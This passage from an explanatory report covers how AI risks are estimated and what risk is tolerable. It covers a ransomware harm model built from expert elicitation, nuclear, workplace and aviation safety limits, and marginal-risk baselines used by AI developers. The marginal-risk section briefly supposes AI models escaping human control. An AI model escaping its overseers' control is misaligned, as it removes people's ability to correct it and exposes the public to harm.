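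| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | $50,000 to $400,000 in ransom, plus $0.3 million to $1.5 million in recovery costs | Surveys of victims and data on payments |

Multiplying the central estimates gives about $102 million a year.

#### Asking experts what AI would change

Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI would change each factor. They measured AI ability with two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. There are no data on how a benchmark score translates into, for example, the number of active gangs, so they used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements as numbers.

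Of 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. For each of a series of increasingly difficult benchmark tasks, the experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete tasks up to that difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between the two. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the disagreements, and the experts made their final estimates separately.

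The simulation drew all its values from one expert at a time, so if an expert was pessimistic about everything, that pessimism carried through the whole calculation instead of averaging out.

Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently ignoring that baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The experts also varied widely in how well their stated uncertainty matched how far their estimates were from the rest of the group's.

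A study like this takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues ran it for only one of the nine models. For the others, they had an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of security expert. They compared the two approaches on the ransomware case. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

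#### What the models found

With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the ransomware case was $103 million a year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The $1 million difference between this and the earlier $102 million doesn't measure how much AI adds, because the earlier figure is the product of central estimates, while this one is the peak of a distribution with a long tail of much worse outcomes. For an AI system that can do every task in both benchmarks, the most likely figure rises to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

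Expected harm rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which cover espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. Some of the fall is therefore probably due to the method rather than to AI.

The models assume that attackers can bypass any safeguards on the AI and leave out most of what defenders might do in response. Both choices raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the comparisons are useful for setting priorities.

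The six-step method works best for crimes that already happen, because past cases provide a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adopts the same method for misuse but treats AI that automates AI research separately.

### Whether uncertain numbers are worth having

A figure like £100 million is three guesses multiplied together, though it looks like a measurement. A more detailed model is not necessarily better. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such poor data. A detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its results depend heavily on assumptions with little evidence behind them. There is also no good way to check the estimates, because the AI catastrophes that these models are meant to anticipate have not happened. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of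 past floods.

Bengio answered part of this objection in the interim edition, arguing that even estimates too uncertain to rely on can inform important decisions, clarify the assumptions behind a judgement about risk, and help test other decision rules, such as those based on what a model can do.

In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues chose 200 attempts per gang per year after weighing three other figures. One was 150, based on how much work a gang can handle. The other two were 350, based on past successes, and 400, based on how many ransoms a gang needs to keep going. Both of these assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate they become roughly 550 and 625, which are both above the model's 95th percentile of 500. Anyone can find this inconsistency and argue about how to fix it because the numbers are public, which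 would not be possible if the only published result were a rating of "moderate risk".

But this only works for assumptions that are in the model. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current models give something like a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a few of the ways harm could happen. AI systems used as simulated experts may also share the blind spots of the systems they are helping to assess.

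A newspaper or a board paper is also more likely to repeat the single figure "£100 million" than the range "£6.25 million to £1.6 billion". Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to present AI risk estimates so that they are useful and still show the uncertainty, and warned of "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose vetting users would cost the developer in the hospital case £2 million a year and prevent half of the added harm. Even at the bottom of the range, it would prevent about £3 million of harm a year, so it is worth doing wherever in the range the true figure lies. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of the total damage and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. It is much harder to use the same estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable.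 If the limit were £50 million a year, the central estimate would be twice the limit, but the range would extend far above and below the limit.

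## How safety-critical industries decide what risk is acceptable

The £50 million limit in the hospital example is invented, because nobody has set a real one for harm from general-purpose AI. Regulators of nuclear power, workplaces and aircraft do have such figures, though some are goals rather than legal limits.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals in 1986. Nuclear plants should pose "no significant additional risk to life and health" to any individual, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other ways of generating electricity. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, gives the numbers behind these words:

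- For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

An industry guide for new types of reactor converts these percentages into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer.

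Estimating deaths requires assumptions about the wind and how fast people evacuate, so NRC staff usually work with two simpler figures. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can leave should happen less than once in 100,000 years. In the earlier example of a reactor that loses its outside power, the chain of events would damage the core about once in 200,000 years, which is a twentieth of the first figure. The NRC's advisory committee supported a rule of thumb that no single problem should account for more than about a tenth.

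A plant gets a licence by meeting detailed rules on design, construction and operation, not by meeting any of these figures. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the estimates were too uncertain to be a licensing condition. The NRC instead uses the goals to judge whether the rules are strict enough. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, reminded the commissioners that the policy "was not a regulation", although it had influenced how staff decide whether to order improvements at existing plants.

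### Workers and the public in Britain

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most workplace risks and divides them into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The figures below come from HSE's 2001 general policy, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and give one person's annual risk of death.

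| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

These are guidelines, and other industries do not always use the exact limits for nuclear risk, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) notes in its copy of the nuclear document. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

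According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a British worker's risk of a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the upper limit. The upper limit therefore matters mainly in unusually dangerous jobs. In most jobs, the ALARP rule determines how far employers must reduce risk.

### How ALARP works

The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal ruled that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

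1. Estimate the risk to the people most exposed. If it is above the upper limit, reduce it whatever the cost, or stop the activity.
2. Adopt established good practice, which is usually enough for everyday hazards.
3. List further safety measures and compare them all with the same starting point.
4. Adopt the measures that reduce risk most, unless their cost is grossly disproportionate. Bampton (2025), in slides for the British Occupational Hygiene Society, points out that HSE cannot accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

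Inspectors then decide case by case whether the operator has done enough, as HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025) describes. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves its detailed ALARP guidance for work so unusual that no good practice exists yet, and for sites where a disaster is possible.

#### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people are always on shift in a control room at a chemical plant. An explosion would kill all five, and engineers estimate its probability at 1 in 2,500 a year. Twenty people share the shifts equally, so each is present a quarter of the time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this way each year. This risk is in the middle region. An automatic shutdown system would prevent three-quarters of the explosions.

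| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the system | 5 ÷ 2,500 | 0.002 a year |
| Deaths prevented | 0.002 × 0.75 | 0.0015 a year |
| Deaths prevented over the plant's remaining 30 years | 0.0015 × 30 | 0.045 |
| Value of preventing them, at £1 million per death | 0.045 × £1 million | £45,000 |
| Highest cost the operator must accept, if "gross" means more than three times the benefit | £45,000 × 3 | £135,000 |

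An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify spending £100,000 on a system whose benefit is only £45,000, but ALARP requires the operator to install it. ALARP would not require a system that cost £1 million. The £100,000 system lowers each worker's risk to 1 in 40,000, which is still in the middle region, so the operator has to consider the next measure on the list.

Both the factor of three and the £1 million can be disputed. HSE has no fixed factor. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested up to three for workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. The £1 million was HSE's benchmark in 2001, taken from appraisals of road schemes. HSE says this figure is not the value a court or society would put on a real person's life, and that higher values are appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse.

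Fitting a measure to an existing plant may be grossly disproportionate even if every new plant must have it. The American test is less strict for operators. Once a plant meets the legal standard of "adequate protection", the NRC can order an improvement only if it increases safety substantially and the benefit justifies the cost.

Public concern sometimes outweighs the calculation. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Deaths in such activities had been rare, and the government normally licensed only high-risk work such as making explosives. But it introduced licences for adventure companies after a public consultation confirmed that people wanted them.

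### Aviation

US and European aviation regulators set their strictest limit for catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people on board. Each such failure must be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

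According to the European guidance, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from past accident rates. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which allows each failure one occurrence per billion flight hours.

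Nobody can confirm such a figure with test flights, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take over 300 years to reach a billion hours. So manufacturers have to show by analysis that they meet the limit.

### Where the figures came from

Regulators often start by comparing a new risk with one that people already live with. HSE's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, is close to the chance of dying on Britain's roads in the late 1980s. The NRC's advisory committee compared nuclear power with coal in its first proposal, in 1980. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of ten deaths from cancer and a goal of fewer than two.

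Two well-known studies suggest that people who tolerate one risk often will not tolerate another of the same size, although comparisons like this assume they will.

#### What people do

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident statistics to infer what risks people accept, a method known as revealed preferences. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established activities by trial and error. Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electric power, and compared them with the benefits, measured by what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income.

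Starr found that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from imposed ones with the same benefit. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

But the statistics show only what people put up with. They may not know the risk, or may have no alternative.

#### What people say

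In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, directly about what risks they found acceptable. This approach is known as expressed preferences. The participants judged the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power, and said how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people take them voluntarily and whether they cause dread.

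The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefit. This undermines Starr's assumption that existing levels of risk are acceptable. The level of risk participants considered acceptable did rise with the benefit, and they would accept more risk if it was voluntary and familiar. The nine characteristics largely reduced to two, roughly how unfamiliar a risk is and how dreadful its consequences are. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both.

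Members of one civic group do not represent a whole country, but both studies found that people treat voluntary and imposed risks differently. HSE's limits fit this pattern, although its limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers, not 1,000 times. The NRC's advisers also proposed giving extra weight to disasters by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. One accident with 1,000 deaths would then count as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each. The final goals do not include this weighting.

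#### Public argument

Studies could inform the figures, but regulators still had to defend them in public. Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for public discussion. HSE did so in 1988 and revised them in 1992.

The American goals followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted. The NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment and tried out a revised version for two years. As one result, the cancer goal covered people within ten miles of the plant instead of 50. This made the goal harder to meet, because people who live farther away face less risk and would have lowered the average.

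### What the AI reports took from nuclear power

In the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio wrote that nuclear operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that figure in 1986 only for large releases, per year of operation, and as a guideline for its staff to examine further. The staff gave up trying to define "large release" in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the NRC's safety goals.

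The interim edition credits its source, a 2009 document called *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors*, to the NRC. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a paper with the same title and year and sent it to the NRC's advisers. The paper describes one in a million as a goal for new designs, for which each manufacturer had to define a large release itself. The institute argues that the manufacturers all chose strict definitions.

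The first full edition leaves out the figure but says that some regulators require estimates to stay below set thresholds. Both editions praise the method because a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, in a way that the public and outside experts can follow. The NRC's goals are not legal requirements, but their history supports this argument. Outsiders could object to the draft goals, and anyone can now compare a plant's estimated risk with the published figure.

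The 2026 edition drops the passage containing this argument. Its short entry on probabilistic risk assessment covers the technique but not who should set the limit. This is a loss, because better estimates cannot settle who has the right to accept a risk on other people's behalf.

### How numerical limits fail

A risk limit is useful only if operators can estimate the risk accurately. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and at least five had suffered a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 years of reactor operation, while the American goal is less than one per 10,000. The goal did not apply to Soviet or Japanese reactors, and one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, so the record does not prove that American estimates are wrong. But the Union of Concerned Scientists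 (2019) argues that risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than experience shows. The Nuclear Energy Institute also acknowledged, two years before Fukushima, that estimates for new designs generally left out earthquakes. Manufacturers assessed earthquake risk separately and did not add it to the total.

Companies can also classify a failure as less severe, so that it faces a looser limit. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation, so it did not classify one as catastrophic, and the strictest limit and the ban on single faults that cause catastrophic failures did not apply. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

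*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the way industry uses targets like HSE's. One easy mistake is to check hazards separately against a limit meant for a person's total risk. If a worker faces 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, each hazard is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the worker's total risk is about 1 in 500.

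### What made agreement possible

Reactors and aircraft are bounded systems with a known purpose. The NRC could therefore define its safety goals by distance from the plant, and aviation regulators could divide the accident risk they allowed among a rough number of possible failures. The NRC could also compare reactor risks with records of deaths from other causes, and aviation regulators had records of past accidents to compare with.

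Regulators could also count the harm, partly because they left out harms they could not measure. The NRC excluded sabotage from its goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk, so even nuclear power in the United States has no agreed numerical tolerance for deliberate attacks. In 2000 NRC staff advised against a numerical goal for land contamination because their methods for predicting it were too weak, even though Chernobyl had shown how serious it could be.

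A single regulator could also enforce its decision. Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents but left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to define it. A company that disagrees with the NRC cannot get a licence for a commercial reactor from another American agency, and the NRC can impose requirements beyond its existing rules if a new hazard appears.

Nuclear regulators also had time to work out what risk was acceptable. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a numerical safety criterion for reactors in 1967. The NRC settled its safety goals 19 years later, when most American power reactors were still of the same basic type.

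## Why the reports found no agreed risk tolerance for general-purpose AI

No edition of the International AI Safety Report states outright that the world has no agreed risk tolerance for general-purpose AI. Readers must infer this from several narrower statements that differ between editions.

### What each edition says

The interim edition's section on risk management does not use the term "risk tolerance". Bengio opened it with the difficulty of managing and measuring the risks. He came closest to the subject when he discussed the voluntary limits that some developers had set on what their models could do, which were meant to keep risk to an acceptable level. He wanted more work on whether the limits would work, and did not say what level was acceptable or to whom.

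The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined risk tolerance as the level of risk an organisation is willing to take on. According to the report, developers and the companies that deploy their models often set this level themselves, though policymakers can give guidance and restrict unacceptable risks.

The 2026 definition is also about organisations, but Bengio and colleagues added that AI companies often set their tolerances implicitly, through policies and practices. Some companies had begun to formalise risk acceptance criteria, which are written rules for judging whether an estimated risk is acceptable. Acceptable thresholds may also vary across regions because of differences in institutions, cultures and politics. According to the 2026 chapter, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

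*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) states more directly than any report in the series that global governing efforts have yet to agree on appropriate risk tolerances for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and their paper is mainly about military use.

### An organisation's tolerance and a society's

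The reports define risk tolerance only for organisations, but a company and a society can reasonably accept different amounts of the same risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique called risk bearing capacity, which is used to assess how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. In the hospital ransomware case, the model adds an estimated £100 million of harm a year, nearly all of it to hospitals and their patients. Unless a court makes the developer pay, the developer could bear that risk indefinitely, but that is irrelevant to whether patients should bear it.

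Few developers state even their own tolerance in a form that outsiders could check. The reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 7% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer's document describes dangerous abilities that would trigger action, so readers have to infer how much risk the company accepts. The reviewers wanted a maximum acceptable level for each kind of risk, ideally a probability combined with a severity, measured in deaths or economic damage, for example.

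A company can also revise its tolerance without asking anyone. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of these documents, quotes one developer's rule against releasing a model with "high" risk. The later version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. This may be just as safe if the safeguards work, but the developer judges whether they do.

### Why agreement is hard

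#### Experts disagree about the size of the risk

According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it effectively zero. Most researchers fall between these extremes. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which indicates that a minority gave much higher figures. A slightly reworded version of the question produced a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard.

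People can agree on how much risk to accept without agreeing on how large the risk is. For example, two engineers who disagree about how much a bridge will hold can still agree that it must hold 40 tonnes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals even though it thought the risk estimates were too uncertain to use for licensing.

People choose a limit partly based on what it would forbid. Suppose a government proposed that AI development must carry less than a 0.1% chance of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at zero might see the rule as needless paperwork, while someone who puts it at 5% would see it as an order to stop. They are then likely to argue about the limit as well as the risk estimate.

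Some researchers would rather depend less on estimates. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out that people can know AI helps with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow. They describe a guide that advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep the capacity to adapt. A hospital could, for example, keep backups off the network, which is sensible across a wide range of attack probabilities. But this approach doesn't settle whether a developer should release the model or how many backups a health ministry should buy.

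#### People disagree about what counts as harm

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in its definition of intolerable risk. A change in norms that one group finds unwelcome may be what another group has campaigned for. The first draft, in November 2024, covered malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. Three months later, after a workshop and written feedback, the researchers had added harms such as large-scale discrimination and job losses.

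Disagreement over some harms is a weak reason for having no tolerance at all. Hardly anyone disputes that a cancelled operation is a harm. Governments could first agree on a limit for deaths and injuries and postpone the contested harms, much as American nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their goals. The postponed harms could then get less attention. Ziosi and colleagues already see this problem in developers' criteria, which are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights because tests of what a model can do don't reveal those risks.

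#### Many of the people at risk did not choose it

People harmed by an AI-assisted attack, such as a patient whose operation is cancelled, never agreed to the release of the model that helped the attacker. Starr and Fischhoff both found that people accept much less risk when someone else imposes it, which is a reason to set a strict limit. But the lack of consent cannot explain why general-purpose AI has no agreed limit, because nuclear regulators set limits for people who had not chosen to live near a reactor.

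The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk is harder to apply to AI. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has one upper limit on risk for workers and a stricter one for the public. But a general-purpose model poses a partly voluntary risk to someone who asks it for medical advice and an involuntary one to a hospital patient whose care involves it, and the developer cannot easily put different safeguards on the model for each.

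How harm is distributed matters too. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. One adds it up, so one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. The other treats the single long disability as worse. In Starr's view, democratic governments use a mixture of both. A reader can't tell from a total such as £100 million whether a few people bear most of the harm or many people each bear a little.

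#### Risks and benefits cross borders

An attacker in one country can use a model built in a second country against a hospital in a third. According to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the United States and China together produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, so most governments face risks from models developed elsewhere. Their citizens also benefit from those models. Public opinion on the balance of risks and benefits differs between countries and is changing unevenly. In many of the 30 countries polled by Ipsos, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A different poll found that opinion in Australia moved the other way between 2024 and 2026.

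Aircraft also cross borders, yet American and European regulators arrived at the same limit for catastrophic failures. Governments have tried to do something similar for AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A year after Paris, Bengio and colleagues still thought that acceptable thresholds might vary across regions.

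#### The harms have no common unit

Deaths and money are the easiest harms to combine. In an Australian exercise, experts rated threats on a scale where "severe" meant 200 to 1,000 deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion of economic harm, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*. Dividing the dollar figures by the deaths makes one death equivalent to $10 million at the bottom of the class and $20 million at the top. The overall rating for people using AI to get dangerous capabilities was "severe", but 42% of the experts chose "catastrophic", the next class up. A shared scale therefore helps people compare their judgements, but they can still disagree.

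There is no accepted way to weigh deaths against harms such as discrimination in hiring or a loss of trust in elections. Benefits are also hard to weigh against these harms, and the risk people will tolerate normally depends on what they get in return. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers weigh risks against benefits, but that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be quantified. One alternative, which climate planners use, is to test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. This avoids converting everything into a single unit, but someone still has to decide how badly an option may do on each measure.

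Regulators in other industries have dealt with most of these difficulties, though rarely all at once. These difficulties make a single numerical limit for all of general-purpose AI unlikely, but a limit for one well-defined harm, such as deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals, looks much more achievable.

### Who should decide

Raman and colleagues want limits on intolerable risk that developers could adopt or regulators could write into law. They recommend setting them through deliberation among many groups, with safety margins to allow for errors in the estimates. They acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They therefore aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and prefer to err on the side of safety, so that governments can prevent severe harm instead of responding to it.

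Under that approach, a wide safety margin applied to poor data will sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and whether anyone could reverse them. The case for acting early is stronger for an engineered pandemic than for inaccurate tax advice.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that, without limits that society has agreed, AI developers decide what risk is acceptable, "including number of deaths". They draw on Starr's view that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, while elected representatives and public bodies decide whether to accept it. They also accuse developers and AI safety organisations of using an arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify weaker standards.

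Developers can reply that someone has to decide whether to release a model when it is ready, and that no public body has given them a numerical risk tolerance. A developer that refused to choose a tolerance would still set one in effect by releasing or withholding the model. Measuring risk and deciding how much to accept were also less separate in nuclear power than the argument suggests. Starr himself proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and engineers on an advisory committee drafted the first American safety goals. But the public could object to those goals before officials adopted them.

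The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members define thresholds to keep a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks within acceptable levels. A company's interests and the public's may be fairly close on these risks, since a company would hardly want to cause a catastrophe. But more ordinary harms, such as extra ransomware attacks, may hurt the public a lot with little loss to the company.

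### Marginal risk as a standard

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, so they do not have to say how much total risk from AI is acceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers this sensible in general, because marginal risk is easier to measure and shows what difference a model makes. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

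The approach is particularly attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that releasing such a model adds minimal risk if it only does what cheap tools already do. It also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with those tools, so there is often little evidence for the claim that a model adds little risk.

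*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as an amount, not a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The baseline also has to be clear. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the harm that would happen without language models as its baseline, which works for ransomware but not for an AI system that escapes human control.

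#### How the baseline rises

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for comparing risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one.

In a hypothetical example, a developer will accept up to £20 million of added harm a year from a release, and each new model adds £15 million to the existing annual harm.

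| Release | Added harm, post-AI baseline | Added harm, pre-AI baseline | Decision with post-AI baseline | Decision with pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £15 million | £15 million | Release | Release |
| Second | £15 million | £30 million | Release | Hold back |
| Fifth | £15 million | £75 million | Release | Hold back |

With the post-AI baseline, every model passes, but the total still reaches £75 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem because no single step looks alarming.

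The pre-AI baseline also has a fault: it can count against a model even when attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's. Holding the model back may then prevent nothing, and its developer would lose business because of harm that other companies had caused. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when they judge marginal risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

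Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably check all this, because competitors do not publish everything about their safeguards. They argue that even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the other model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. And if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

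The method can also make a large risk look small. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes it for justifying unacceptable risks, and a reply gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with only two. Each company could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although each is running an 80% risk. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold each of them liable.

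One remedy is to report both overall and marginal risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a clause similar to OpenAI's, but the company rewrote the policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version commits Anthropic to a report every three to six months that assesses both kinds of risk and explains its decisions to continue. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

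Publishing the overall risk figure would reveal a rising baseline, but only a limit on total risk would stop the rise. Aviation regulators divided their limit among the possible failures of one aircraft, but an AI regulator would have to divide its limit among competing companies and reserve some for companies that do not exist yet.

### What risk the public says it would accept

The most direct evidence on societal risk tolerance comes from a survey of 933 Australians, summarised by University of Queensland psychologist Noetel (2026) in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Of those surveyed, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending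 lifespans by 20 years.

These answers suggest that many people want the risk from AI to be much lower than current forecasts put it. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. But the public split about evenly on the last question, which described a trade-off with unusually large benefits. Respondents also did not have to live with the delay they endorsed, and some might feel differently if it postponed a treatment they needed.

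"As safe as aviation" is also ambiguous. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If AI had the same risk per conversation, and people held a billion conversations a day, it would kill about 33 people a day, or 12,000 a year. If AI had to match aviation's yearly total instead, the limit would be 150 deaths a year. These two readings of the same survey answer differ by a factor of 80. The headline figure of 4,000 corresponds to about 600,000 deaths a year, which is an average over possible catastrophes, not a count of current deaths.

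Polls in the United States provide more evidence about who should set limits than about where to set them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When asked to choose between policies, respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. But voters can want mandatory standards without having a view on how many deaths a year those standards should allow.

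Answers to broader questions vary from poll to poll. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the figure at 46% in February. The Lowy question offered only two answers, which may have pushed undecided people to one side. An 18-point gap on such a simple question is a reason not to derive a numerical tolerance from any single poll, though polls could still show whether a proposed limit is far from what most people want.

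### One estimate under two tolerances

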